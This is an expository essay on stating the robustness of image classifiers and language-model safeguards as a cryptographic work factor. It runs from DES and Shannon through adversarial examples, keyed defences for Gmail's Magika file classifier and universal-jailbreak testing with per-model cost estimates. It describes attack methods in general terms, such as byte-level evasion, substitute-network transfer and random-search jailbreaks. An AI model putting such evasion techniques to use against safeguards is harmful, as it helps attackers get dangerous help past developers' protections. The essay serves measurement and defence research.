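# Stating the robustness of classifiers and language models as a work factor, in the manner of cryptographic security levels

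## What does it mean to say that a cipher has 128 bits of security?

A cipher uses a secret key to turn a readable message into an unreadable one and back again. Cryptographers state a cipher's strength as its work factor, the amount of work an attacker would have to do to break it. Breaking a cipher with 128 bits of security takes about 2^128 operations, or roughly 3.4 × 10^38. The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the work factor, so each additional bit doubles the work.

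People also attack machine learning systems. They alter images so that a classifier mislabels them, and they phrase requests so that a chatbot gives help its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers usually report robustness as the percentage of attacks that succeed under a fixed set of rules, which mostly leaves out the attacker's effort. Whether an image classifier or a chatbot's safeguards could be given a security level like a cipher's depends on what that level means for a cipher, and on how much of that meaning comes from features that only ciphers have.

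### Keys and brute force

A modern key is a string of bits, each 0 or 1. A key of n bits can take 2^n values, since every added bit doubles the possibilities. Cryptographers assume that the attacker knows everything about the cipher except the key. The attacker can then always use brute-force search, decrypting an intercepted message under each possible key in turn until the result makes sense. On average the right key turns up halfway through the list, after 2^(n−1) trials, but people tend to ignore the factor of two and say that breaking an n-bit key this way takes about 2^n trials.

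The best-known case is the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, which IBM designed, the US National Security Agency modified and the US government adopted in 1977 for unclassified data. DES keys have 56 bits, so there are about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys. In the 1990s US officials maintained that decrypting a single DES message would take multimillion-dollar networks of computers months. To show otherwise, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties nonprofit, built a machine from an ordinary personal computer and a large array of custom chips in under a year, for less than $250,000. In July 1998 the machine found the key to a public challenge message after 56 hours, testing 88 billion keys a second. The decrypted message read "It's time for those 128-, 192-, and 256-bit keys". Rambus gives a slightly higher rate, 92 billion keys a second across more than 37,000 search units, and notes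 that most of the money went on one-time research and design, so a second machine would have cost much less.

EFF was somewhat lucky to find the key in 56 hours, since at 88 billion keys a second its machine could try only about a quarter of the keys in that time. The average search would have taken 4.7 days and the longest 9.5. Six months later, according to EFF's *Cracking DES* page, the same machine and nearly 100,000 volunteers' PCs tried 245 billion keys a second and solved another challenge in 22 hours and 15 minutes.

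Brute force against DES took 2^56 trials in both 1977 and 1999, but the price of a trial fell. This is a good reason to state strength in operations and convert to days or dollars separately, as hardware changes. Against a 128-bit key, the machine that broke DES in 1998 would need about 6 × 10^19 years on average, and a machine a billion times faster would still need 60 billion years.

### Shannon's man-hours and the work factor

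Brute force sets a ceiling on a cipher's strength and nothing more, because a cheaper attack may exist. In 1949 Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, illustrated this with simple substitution, the puzzle-book cipher in which each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are 26! ways to assign the letters, about 4 × 10^26, which makes the key worth some 88 bits. Shannon imagined an electronic device that tried one key every microsecond and worked out that it would need around 3 × 10^12 years. (He took 26! to be half its true value, so the answer should be nearer 6 × 10^12, not that it matters.)

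Yet people solve these ciphers by hand. A solver can test a guess about one letter without knowing the other 25, and so recovers the key piece by piece. Shannon calculated that a simple frequency count on a 200-letter message removes about 12 of the 26 decimal digits of uncertainty about the key, or about 40 bits. If every test could split the remaining keys in half, a solver would need 88 tests instead of 10^26.

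Key size was therefore no measure of strength, and Shannon instead proposed the "work characteristic" W(N), the work in man-hours needed to find the key from N letters of intercepted text, averaged over all messages and keys. W(N) drops as N grows, because more text gives the attacker more to go on, and eventually it levels off. In a good practical cipher, W(N) stays high up to the number of letters that users expect to send under one key, so that the enemy either never finishes or finishes when the information is stale. A strength figure of this kind always applies to a particular amount of intercepted text. Shannon also saw that such a figure is hard to establish, because the designer has to maximise the minimum work over every method of attack, including methods that nobody has thought of yet. Many systems built to resist all the known methods had fallen to new ones.

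The phrase "work factor" came to computer security from the analysis of physical security. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder included it in their 1975 survey of how computers protect information, as the principle of comparing the work needed to get round a mechanism with the resources of the likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which has 26^4, or 456,976, possibilities. Typing them all at a terminal, at ten seconds a try, would take 53 days, so four letters would be enough for many purposes. A computer that tries a million a second would finish in under half a second.

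Saltzer and Schroeder listed work factor among the principles that apply only imperfectly to computers, because the work factor of many protection mechanisms cannot be calculated directly. A systematic attack on these mechanisms, such as trying every key in a list, may be logically impossible. The attacker then has to wait for an accidental hardware failure or search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. A cipher avoids this problem to some extent because its designers build it around a large set of equally likely keys. A neural network has no obvious equivalent of that set, and searching for an input that fools it may be more like hunting for a bug than trying keys.

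### Asymptotic and concrete security

To defend a figure like 2^128, cryptographers need a definition of security with concrete numbers, but much of the theory uses an asymptotic definition, which has none. Under this definition, a scheme has a security parameter n, a setting such as key length that the defender can raise. The scheme is secure if every attacker whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in n (such as n^2 or n^10) has a negligible chance of success. A chance is negligible if, for every positive polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough.

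The asymptotic definition of security gives little help to an engineer who has to choose n. Suppose the fastest attack takes 2^n operations on one scheme and 2^(n/20) on another, and an attacker who does less work has a proportionally smaller chance of success. Both functions outgrow every polynomial, so both schemes count as secure. But at n = 128, breaking the first takes 2^128 operations and breaking the second takes about 84. The second scheme needs n = 2,560 to reach 2^128. The definition can also reject a scheme that is hard to break in practice. An attack that takes n^12 operations is polynomial and therefore counts as a break, but at n = 2,000 it takes about 2^132 operations, more than a brute-force search of a 128-bit key.

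The concrete approach defines security with explicit numbers. In lecture slides from Purdue University, a scheme is (T, ε)-secure if no attacker who runs for time T or less breaks it with a probability above ε. For an ideal cipher with a 128-bit key, where the attacker can only guess keys, T trials succeed with probability T/2^128. An attacker who makes 2^100 trials therefore has a chance of 2^-28, and one who makes a single guess has a chance of 2^-128. By the same calculation, EFF's machine had a 0.44 percent chance of finding its DES key in any given hour. Such a pair can be converted into a single number of bits in more than one way. The elapsed time for a given T also depends on the hardware. According to the slides, 2^60 processor cycles take nine years on one 4 GHz processor and less than a minute on the fastest supercomputer.

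Much of the concrete approach goes back to *The Security of the Cipher Block Chaining Message Authentication Code* (Bellare, Kilian and Rogaway, 2000), first presented in 1994. A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short tag that a sender computes from a message and a shared key so that the receiver can check who sent it. Banks relied heavily on one called CBC-MAC, which runs a block cipher (a cipher that scrambles blocks of a fixed size, 64 bits in DES) over the message one block at a time and mixes each result into the next block. Nobody had proved that CBC-MAC was secure, even if the block cipher was. An asymptotic theorem would not have helped, because it describes what happens as the key or block length grows, and DES has one fixed length for each.

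Bellare and colleagues defined an "insecurity function", which gives the highest probability with which any attacker with given resources can break the scheme. The resources are the running time t and the number q of tagged messages the attacker sees. Bellare and colleagues insisted on keeping t and q separate because a system's design often limits how many messages an attacker can collect, while only the attacker limits the computing done outside the system. This is the (T, ε) idea with ε written as a function instead of a single value.

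Their main result is an inequality. Consider an attacker who tries to tell CBC-MAC tags from the output of a truly random function, which is at least roughly as easy as forging a tag. The attacker's advantage, meaning the improvement over plain guessing, is at most

(advantage against the block cipher itself, with comparable resources) + q²m² / 2^(l−1),

where m is the number of blocks in each message and l is the number of bits in a block. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete* (2013) has a claim of the sort an engineer would want to get out of this. It concerns CBC-MAC with AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, whose blocks have 128 bits: an attacker limited to 2^100 bit operations and 2^50 message blocks breaks it with probability at most 2^-20. With l = 128 and qm = 2^50, the second term is 2^100/2^127, or 2^-27, which fits inside the claim with room to spare. With the 64-bit blocks of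 DES the same traffic makes the second term larger than 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.

No proof gives the value of the first term. Bellare and colleagues would estimate it from what cryptanalysts currently know about attacking the block cipher, and they call such values conjectural. The concrete statement therefore combines a theorem with an informed belief about the underlying cipher.

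Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997), in *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, extended the approach to encryption. They separately counted the attacker's running time, the number of messages the attacker gets encrypted and the amount of ciphertext, and again took the maximum advantage over all attackers within those limits. They compared caring only about polynomial time to asking whether a problem has a polynomial-time algorithm without asking how fast it is. The difference matters in practice because security proofs usually work by reduction, a method of converting any attack on the scheme into an attack on some underlying hard problem. If the conversion is inefficient, the guarantee is weaker. For example, a reduction that loses a factor of 2^40 turns a 128-bit assumption into an 88-bit guarantee, and the defender has to make up the difference with a larger security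 parameter and a slower scheme. The concrete analysis also distinguished encryption methods that look alike asymptotically. Given a perfect block cipher, one standard way of encrypting long messages (counter mode) leaves the attacker no advantage, while another (cipher block chaining) leaves an advantage that grows with the square of the amount of data.

### NIST's strength levels

In practice, most engineers look up a cipher's security level in the tables of SP 800-57, a guideline from NIST, the US standards institute. The newest revision, the sixth, is *Recommendation for Key Management* by Barker and Barker (2025), a draft released for public comment in December 2025. It follows the fifth revision by Barker (2020). The levels are 112, 128, 192 and 256 bits. A strength of s bits means that breaking the algorithm takes 2^s "operations of some kind".

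| Strength in bits | Symmetric cipher | RSA key length | Elliptic-curve key length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | Triple DES with three keys (now barred for new data) | 2,048 | 224–255 |
| 128 | AES-128 | 3,072 | 256–383 |
| 192 | AES-192 | 7,680 | 384–511 |
| 256 | AES-256 | 15,360 | 512 or more |

Key length equals strength for AES but for few other systems. Triple DES uses three 56-bit keys, or 168 bits in total, but has only 112 bits of strength because there are better attacks than trying every combination. RSA, a public-key system, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, and factoring a 3,072-bit number takes far less computation than trying 2^3072 keys. Increasing RSA's strength from 128 to 256 bits requires a key five times as long.

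The figures are maximums that hold only if users generate and handle their keys properly, and Barker and Barker remark that users often do not. The weakest component also limits the security of the whole system. For example, a 256-bit key provides only 128 bits of security once it has been sent encrypted under AES-128.

Barker and Barker also write in the draft that advances in cryptanalysis and the prospect of quantum computers have called into question the practice of giving the same strength figure to very different kinds of algorithm. For algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, NIST instead has five categories, each defined by comparison with a familiar problem. Breaking a Category 1 algorithm is as hard as a key search on a cipher with a 128-bit key. Breaking a Category 2 algorithm is as hard as finding two inputs with the same output in a 256-bit hash function (a function that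 turns an input of any length into a 256-bit output). The categories continue up to a key search with 256 bits. One advantage of these comparisons is that NIST can put off deciding what counts as one operation and whether to count the attacker's logic gates and memory as well.

### Attack success in machine learning

A classifier is a program, trained on labelled examples, that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "truck" or "dog" for a photograph. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make the classifier get it wrong. For images, the attacker usually starts from a picture x and looks for an altered picture x′ that the classifier mislabels and whose distance from x is within a limit δ, the perturbation budget. Without this limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a truck with one of a dog and count the label "dog" as an error. Robust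 accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right when an attacker may alter each one within the budget.

For language models, the corresponding attack is the jailbreak, an input that gets the model to give help its developer tried to prevent through training or filters. Researchers usually report an attack success rate (ASR). This may be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeds, and the two can differ greatly. If each attempt independently works 1 percent of the time, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at every request will succeed on about 63 percent of requests.

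These measures include the attacker's work, if at all, only as a setting that the evaluator fixed beforehand. But *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018), a keynote at a security workshop, gave query counts for a published attack that uses only the classifier's outputs. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the attack needed an average of 60,378 queries to find an adversarial example, but only 15,795 for the 20 easiest pictures. An evaluator who reported only whether the attack succeeded would omit this difference.

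The same talk had a slide that compared cryptography, systems security and machine learning by the attacker's probability of success. Nicholas Carlini, crediting Evans, repeated the comparison in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* and gave the probability at which each field calls a system broken. Cryptographers aim for 2^-128 and call a scheme broken at 2^-127. In systems security the figures are 2^-32 and 2^-20, and in machine learning they are 2^-1 and 2^0. A machine learning defence is therefore respectable if it stops half of all attacks, and counts as broken when it stops none. These are round numbers for a lecture, not measurements, but the last one is not much of an exaggeration. Carlini's talk *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* covered 13 defences from leading conferences between 2018 and 2020. He and his co-workers broke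 all 13 and reduced accuracy under attack to roughly zero.

The figures in the comparison are probabilities of success, though, not amounts of work. For a cipher, it is easy to convert between the two. A single guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 2^-128, and every guess takes about the same amount of work, so the attacker expects to make around 2^127 guesses. If a scheme is "broken" at 2^-127, an attack on it is twice as likely to succeed as a single guess.

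To get the 2^-1 figure in machine learning, an evaluator instead picks an attack, runs it on each of many inputs up to some limit, and counts how many inputs it succeeds on. Each attempt can take a great deal of computation, around 2^16 queries in the CIFAR-10 case. Repeating an attempt is also unlike guessing a new key, because an input that survives the attack once may well survive it every time. A success rate of 2^-1 therefore doesn't mean one bit of security. An attack that succeeds on half of a classifier's inputs might take 2^10 operations per success, or 2^60.

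## Can a single trained network have a security level?

The T/2^128 chance of breaking an ideal 128-bit cipher with T guesses is an average over keys. The attacker chooses a program, the user then draws a key at random, and the program runs after that. A program that prints one fixed key is about as fast as a program can be, but it has only a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right.

A trained network involves no such draw. Training has set its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so the network is one fixed function. If an adversarial example x′ exists for it, so does a program that prints x′, even if nobody has found x′ yet. That program breaks the network with certainty in almost no time. The (T, ε) definition covers every program that runs within time T, including this one, so the work factor is close to zero.

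The same is true of a cipher once the user has drawn a key, because a program that prints that key then exists. The 128-bit security level describes the random choice of the key, and a single key has no security level of its own.

### Hash functions and human ignorance

Cryptographers had already met this problem with hash functions. A hash function should be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can find two inputs with the same output. But there are more possible inputs than outputs, so collisions must exist, and so must a short program that prints one. Common hash functions such as SHA-1 have no key that would rule this program out. *Formalizing Human Ignorance* (Rogaway, 2007) calls this the foundations-of-hashing dilemma. In Rogaway's view, a hash function is collision resistant if people cannot find a collision, even though a short program could print one. The blog post *A footnote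 on collision-resistance* likewise takes the claim that SHA-512 is collision resistant to mean that, as far as we know, no human being knows the algorithm that would break it.

The traditional solution is to define collision resistance for a family of hash functions and draw one at random. Theorists call the label of the chosen function its key, although it is public. To fit SHA-1 into this scheme, Rogaway considered treating its 160-bit starting value as the key, or imagining that NIST picked SHA-1 at random from a larger collection. But NIST never indicated that it had drawn anything at random, and a method of finding collisions for the actual starting value would probably work for other values too.

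Rogaway changed the theorems instead of the hash function. Under the usual theorem, if an efficient attack on a protocol exists, then so does an efficient collision-finder, which is worthless when a collision-finder exists anyway. Rogaway's version gives an explicit recipe for turning the attack into a collision-finder. Suppose a signature scheme hashes each message and signs the result, and someone has a program that forges signatures. The recipe runs the forger, answers its requests for signatures, and compares the hash of the forged message with the hashes of the messages already signed. If the hash matches one of them, the recipe has found a collision. If it matches none, the forger has broken the underlying signature scheme. Anyone who can write down a forger can therefore write down either a collision-finder or an attack on the underlying scheme.

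The same approach could work for a system built around a classifier. A procedure that turned any successful attack on the system into an adversarial example for the classifier would show that the system was as strong as the classifier. It wouldn't give a work factor for the classifier itself, just as Rogaway doesn't give one for SHA-1. That figure has to come from the amount of work needed for attacks that people know how to write down.

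### Free precomputation

Attacks that exist but nobody can write down also distort the security levels calculated for systems with keys. *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, by the cryptographers Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange, attributes this to the standard definitions of concrete security, which count the computation needed to run an attack but not the computation needed to find it.

One of their examples is P-256, a NIST elliptic curve with a nominal 128 bits of security. A public key on this curve is a point Q = kP, where P is a public point and k is the owner's secret number. The standard attack takes long pseudorandom walks from point to point. Each step depends only on the current point, so two walks that meet stay together, and the attacker can usually calculate k from such a meeting. The attack takes about 2^128 steps.

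Suppose the attacker has prepared about 2^85 walks of about 2^85 steps each, starting from known multiples of P, and stored the endpoints. A new walk of up to 2^86 steps from Q has a good chance of meeting a prepared walk and finishing at a stored endpoint, which reveals k. By the standard definition, P-256 therefore has only about 86 bits of security. But the preparation takes about 2^170 steps, more than the 2^168 steps needed to attack 2^40 different keys one at a time with no preparation.

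The standard definition also gives AES-128 a security level of only about 2^86, because it does not count a preparation of about 2^128. Bernstein and Lange stress that neither result puts users at any risk. Ignoring preparation lowers the security level of each of these systems by about 42 bits, but it lowers that of a fixed network to zero, because the attacker can do the entire search beforehand and keep only the answer.

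### Drawing a fresh input

One solution is to draw the input at random instead of the key. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2019) defines this as a game like those used in cryptography. A challenger trains a classifier on random examples, draws a new example x with its correct label y, and gives both to the attacker. The attacker can run the classifier on other inputs and must return an x′ within the perturbation budget δ of x. The attacker wins if the classifier gives x′ a wrong label without flagging it as tampered with. The paper also defines a version for one fixed classifier, in which x is still drawn at random.

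A program that prints one stored x′ now nearly always fails, since x′ is close to very few of the pictures the challenger might draw. A table with an answer for every possible picture would be too large to store. The repair doesn't rely on any secret, so it still works when the attacker has the weights.

It assumes that the attacker can't choose the input. Someone who wants a chatbot's help with one particular poison is roughly in that position. But a malware sender can try many files and keep whichever gets through, and some inputs are much easier to attack than others, as in the CIFAR-10 attack that Evans described. With a language model, the requests worth making in some domain may also be few enough for an attacker to store an answer to each.

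The random draw also doesn't stop an attacker from preparing a tool that works on most inputs. This could be a second network trained to produce the alterations, or a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on most harmful requests in a domain.

### Charging for the preparation

Bernstein and Lange propose counting the work of finding an attack as well as the work of running it. An attack program would count only if a small program, representing what people could plausibly come up with, can print it using limited resources. The work of computing a table of 2^85 endpoints would then be included. They also recommend measuring an attack by chip area multiplied by running time. Under this measure the table gives no benefit against P-256, because a chip that could hold it would be enormous.

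Both changes work against large tables, but an adversarial example is tiny. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked Magika, a classifier that Gmail uses to identify the type of an attached file and send it to the right malware scanner. By changing 13 bytes of a file, they made Magika misidentify its type in 90 percent of cases. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so the positions and new values of those 13 bytes fit into about 250 bits. Any size limit that allows a useful attack program also allows one with these 250 bits built in. Bernstein and Lange acknowledge the same weakness for hash functions, where their approach gives a workable definition of collision resistance when the output is about a megabyte long, but not when it is 512 bits.

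A definition like theirs can therefore add to the work factor for a large tool, such as a trained attack network, but not for a short jailbreak. For short attacks, whoever states the work factor has to count the work of the search, as cryptanalysts nearly always do with precomputation. The total applies only to the first attacker, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak without repeating the search.

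### Averaging over training

Training is random because developers start from random weights and shuffle the data, so two runs of the same procedure produce different networks. The full game of Garg and colleagues averages over this randomness too, since the challenger trains a new classifier each time. Developers draw a random seed, whereas NIST may never have drawn SHA-1 from a family of hash functions. If adversarial examples for one network did not work against another trained with a different seed, the seed would act much like a key.

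Adversarial examples made against one network often fool another. *TREND* (2020) reports that, across ten networks trained from different seeds, the seed had little effect on how many adversarial images transferred, while the choice of optimiser (the rule that updates the weights during training) had more. When Nasr and colleagues retrained Magika with a new seed, the success rate of attacks that changed 10 bytes fell from 90 to 35 percent. The drop is substantial, but an attacker with the wrong seed still has attacks that work a third of the time, whereas a wrong AES key decrypts nothing. The researchers recovered most of the lost success rate by training more substitute networks and looking for changes that fooled all of them at once.

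Even if nothing transferred, the average would describe the training procedure and not the network people use. Bernstein and Lange reject the equivalent step in cryptography because users rely on AES, not on a large family of AES variants. A secret seed also doesn't help once the attacker has the weights and can search for adversarial examples on the network directly.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and keyed classifiers

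The defender can also add a secret on purpose. Cryptographers assume that attackers know everything about a cipher except the key, a principle that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a system should withstand capture by the enemy. *The Taboo Trap* (2018) applies this principle to a detector of adversarial inputs. If attackers learn to evade one version, the vendor changes the key.

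A hidden filter, or a hidden prompt that a developer places before the user's text, is secret but is not a key. A cipher's key is chosen at random from a huge set of equally likely values, so cryptographers can calculate the chance of guessing it. Somebody wrote the filter or prompt, though, so there is no known set of alternatives to count. *Block-wise Image Transformation with Secret Key for Adversarially Robust Defense* (2020) also requires a defense's secret to be easy to replace and impossible to extract. Attackers can learn about a hidden filter or prompt from what the system refuses, and after a leak the developer has to design a new one.

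An attacker can often succeed with only partial knowledge of a hidden design. Nasr and colleagues tested a version of Magika that read its three segments of the file from secret positions. Letting each segment shift by up to 256 bytes in either direction gives about 2^27 combinations, but an attacker with up to 2^12 substitute networks, trained with random positions, could succeed more than 90 percent of the time. Sending probe files to narrow down the positions reduced the work further. Nearly right guesses helped the attacker, as they do in solving a substitution cipher letter by letter.

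Other defences use a real key. In *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (2018), the attacker knows the classifier's architecture and training data and can see its outputs, but has no access to a secret block inside it. Similarly, in *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), the attacker knows everything except a fixed string of secret bits and has to plan using random guesses at it. This is close to the cipher's game, and one could state an ε averaged over the secret string.

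Gmail now uses a keyed defence that Nasr and colleagues developed. It splits Magika's 1,536 input bytes into blocks of 16 and puts each block through one round of AES under a secret key before the network reads it. AES-128 normally has ten rounds, but even a few make the network noticeably less accurate. To test the defence, the researchers trained 512 networks with other keys and crafted files to attack them all at once. Few of these files fooled the real classifier, and a well-resourced attacker had to change 50 bytes to succeed even 20 percent of the time.

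A 128-bit key doesn't give a keyed classifier 128 bits of security, because an attacker can fool the classifier without finding the key. *Sitatapatra* (2019) describes networks with keys built into them and concedes that anyone with access to one unit can construct adversarial inputs by observing its outputs. The key only stops those inputs from working on a unit with a different key. *Efficient Key-Based Adversarial Defense for ImageNet by Using Pre-trained Model* (2023) argues for giving every model its own key for the same reason. Individual keys can be expensive. Changing the key in the block-wise scheme requires retraining the model, and *Sitatapatra* rules out individual keys for mass-market devices that sell for a few dollars.

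All of this protection depends on the attacker not having the key. Nasr and colleagues say an attacker with full access could still beat their defence. *SPRINT* (2025), which presents a keyed method for tracing generated images to the model that made them, treats an attack on the true keyed detector as a compromise of the secret and leaves it out of scope. That exclusion is reasonable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but a developer who releases the weights has to release the key with them.

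### Fresh randomness for every query

Some classifiers draw new randomness for every query, for example by adding noise to a picture before labelling it. An attacker doesn't need to discover this randomness the way they would need to discover a cryptographic key. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) points out that the attacker can submit the same input again. If the classifier gets an input right with probability p each time, it gets it right N times in a row with probability p^N. At p = 0.95, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

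Lucas and colleagues also fixed the noise in three randomised defences to see how much the randomness contributed. Two were about as robust as before, at least when one of them combined five or more noisy copies of each picture. The third, which uses an image-generating model to clean up pictures, fell from 88 to 67 percent robust accuracy with a single noise pattern. Alternating between two patterns raised it to 83 percent, and using three restored it fully. Most of the protection evidently came from how these defences process the picture, which an attacker can know in full.

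### A work factor for a fixed model

A fixed model can have a work factor even when its weights are public, because the defender can still average over newly drawn inputs. The work factor is the average work, including preparation, that the best known attack needs to cause a break on an input or request the attacker did not choose. It needs a date, because it depends on which attacks are known, and a description of the attacker's access. If the model runs on a server with a secret key, the average can also include the key, as long as the attacker's queries count towards the work.

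This makes a trained network's security level more like a hash function's collision resistance than a cipher's key strength. SHA-256 has 128 bits of collision resistance because the best known search for a collision takes about 2^128 evaluations, and that figure would no longer hold if someone published a collision.

A single number will often be misleading, because preparing an attack and using it can take very different amounts of work. If preparing an attack on the model takes work P and each new input takes a further W, attacking k inputs takes P + kW. For a classifier where the attacker has to run a new search for every picture, nearly all the work is in W. For a chatbot with a universal jailbreak, W is close to zero, and only whoever finds the jailbreak does the work P.

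## What has to happen before a model counts as broken?

Anyone who measures the work of breaking a chatbot has to decide what counts as success for the attacker. One forbidden answer might be enough, or the attacker might need a prompt that works on most harmful requests in a domain, which takes longer to find. Before measuring anything, cryptographers precisely define the outcome that counts as success, called the break event, usually as the winning condition of a game.

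### The attacker's goal in cryptography

Bellare and Rogaway warn in their chapter *Symmetric Encryption* that an encryption scheme can be insecure even if its key, the obvious target for an attacker, is hard to find. An attacker may be able to read messages without the key, or work out part of a message. Suppose an investor sends a broker an encrypted row of bits, with a 1 for every stock to buy. An eavesdropper who learns only the first bit knows whether the investor is buying stock 1, and one who learns only the sum of the bits knows how many stocks the investor is buying. The list of possible leaks is endless, so Bellare and Rogaway look for a single attacker's goal that covers all of them.

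Cryptographers define secure encryption with a game. A challenger draws a random key and flips a coin to decide whether to encrypt the left or the right message of every pair it receives. The attacker submits one or more pairs of equal-length messages, choosing each pair after seeing the earlier results, and then guesses which side the challenger has been encrypting. The attacker's advantage is 2 × (probability of a correct guess) − 1, which is 0 for random guessing and 1 for always guessing correctly. The scheme is secure if no attacker with practical resources gets a significant advantage.

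Winning this game is deliberately much easier than finding the key. Anyone who could find the key or read the messages could also win the game, so a scheme that prevents the attacker from winning also protects the key and the messages.

The two goals can give very different work factors for the same system. ECB mode, the simplest way to encrypt a long message, cuts the message into blocks and encrypts each one separately under the same key, so equal blocks give equal ciphertext. An attacker can submit a left message with two different blocks and a right message with two equal blocks, then tell which was encrypted by checking whether the two returned blocks match. This works every time with a single query, even if the underlying cipher is AES. Finding the AES-128 key would still take about 2^126 operations, so ECB mode with AES-128 has about 126 bits of security against key recovery but none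 against telling two encryptions apart.

The easier goal matters in practice. Bellare and Rogaway imagine a missile command that sends only "fire" or "don't fire". An eavesdropper who sees a launch after one ciphertext can recognise the order to fire from then on, without finding the key.

Reasonable definitions of the attacker's goal can also differ in strength. In their 1997 paper on encryption, Bellare and colleagues compared four definitions that are asymptotically equivalent and found that some are stronger than others in concrete terms.

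### Breaks that nobody can carry out

Academic cryptographers call a cipher broken when someone finds any attack that takes less work than brute force. Schneier's *A Self-Study Course in Block-Cipher Cryptanalysis* gives the example of an attack that needs 2^110 encryptions where brute force needs 2^128. This would count as a break even if it also needed 2^56 blocks of chosen text or 2^80 units of storage. Such a break may be only a "certificational weakness", evidence that the cipher does not perform as advertised.

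The figure of 2^126 for AES-128 comes from a break of this kind. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) described the first attack to recover a key from the full cipher faster than brute force, with 2^126.1 operations. The attack groups keys that share much of the calculation, so the attacker does the shared part only once per group. It still has to cover every key, and it reduces the work only by a factor of three to five, depending on the key length. For AES-128, the attacker must also get the key's owner to decrypt up to 2^88 blocks of the attacker's choosing, or about 5 × 10^27 bytes. Bogdanov and colleagues say their attacks do not threaten the practical use of AES in any way.

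Readers of The Register's *AES crypto broken by 'groundbreaking' attack* (2011) objected so strongly to the word "broken" that the site added an explanation of what cryptographers mean by it. The site also noted that attacks tend to improve. Researchers found better and better attacks on the hash function MD5 from the mid-1990s until it was no longer secure.

Such a low bar makes sense because a cipher comes with an advertised security level. Losing two bits out of 128 harms nobody, but it reveals a weakness long before it becomes dangerous. Developers of classifiers and chatbots do not usually advertise a figure, so a researcher can only show that a model is weak by making it fail. If a developer did state a work factor, an attack that required less work than that could count as a break, even if it were still far from practical.

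### Wrong labels

For an image classifier, the attacker's goal could be any wrong label on one picture, a particular wrong label, or wrong labels on a certain share of pictures.

If any error counted as a break, a classifier could be broken without an attack. One that mislabels 5 percent of ordinary photographs will make an error after about 20 unaltered ones, which would give it a work factor of little more than 4 bits. The definition therefore has to start from pictures that the classifier gets right.

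Getting a particular wrong label can't be easier than getting any wrong label, since the first includes the second. Suppose the attacker tries random alterations, and each one that causes an error is equally likely to produce any of the wrong labels. A particular label then takes nine times as many trials with ten classes, which adds about 3 bits, or about 10 bits with 1,000 classes. Real classifiers probably confuse trucks with cars more easily than with frogs, so the figure also depends on who picks the label.

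The share of pictures on which an attack must succeed can matter even more. In a hypothetical classifier, attacking a picture takes 2^10 operations for half of all pictures, 2^20 for another 40 percent, and 2^30 for the last 10 percent.

| Break event | Work per picture, in bits |
|---|---|
| An error on a picture that the attacker picks | 10 |
| Errors on half of all pictures | 10 |
| Errors on 90 percent of pictures | 20 |
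| Errors on every picture | 30 |
| An error on a random picture, averaging the work | 27 |

The average is close to the maximum because the hardest tenth of the pictures requires nearly all the work. The gap was smaller in the CIFAR-10 attack that Evans described, where the average picture took about four times as many queries as the 20 easiest.

### From one forbidden reply to real harm

An attacker's easiest goal against a language model is to get one forbidden reply. If each attempt works 1 percent of the time, this takes 100 attempts on average, or less than 7 bits of work. A single reply is a poor measure of danger, because someone planning serious harm would need answers to many questions.

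Testers therefore often look for universal jailbreaks. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried 1,500 jailbreaks on leading models in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. They called a jailbreak universal in a domain if it worked on at least 54 of 72 requests (75 percent). Half of the requests were for dangerous technical details with no stated purpose, and the other half stated the harmful purpose, so a jailbreak that worked on only one kind couldn't pass.

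The estimated cost of breaking a model depends on which domains count. On Grok 4.5, random search found 63 jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain, but none that were universal in biology. If a break requires a universal jailbreak in biology rather than in any domain, the estimated cost rises from about $58 to more than $14,200.

Safeguards are supposed to prevent real harm, but testers can't wait for it to happen. Harm also depends on things outside the model, such as the attacker's skill and equipment and what they could have found through a web search anyway. In practice, the most demanding break event anyone can test is the model giving correct and usable help.

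### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may answer a question incorrectly. Timm and colleagues checked that replies were specific and relevant, but not that they were accurate. Only an expert can judge whether instructions for a bomb would work, and even an expert doesn't know whether the model would have given better ones without the jailbreak.

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by getting models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. They mainly used 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 school mathematics problems, and used standing instructions or extra training to make versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 refuse them. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded mathematics problems to be about subjects such as bombs and drug trafficking, so that the model's existing safety training made it refuse.

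They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured two things separately: how often the model answered at all, and how often those answers were right. The second gives the jailbreak tax,

tax = (B − J) / B,

where B is the accuracy of the original model and J is the accuracy of the jailbroken model on the questions it answered.

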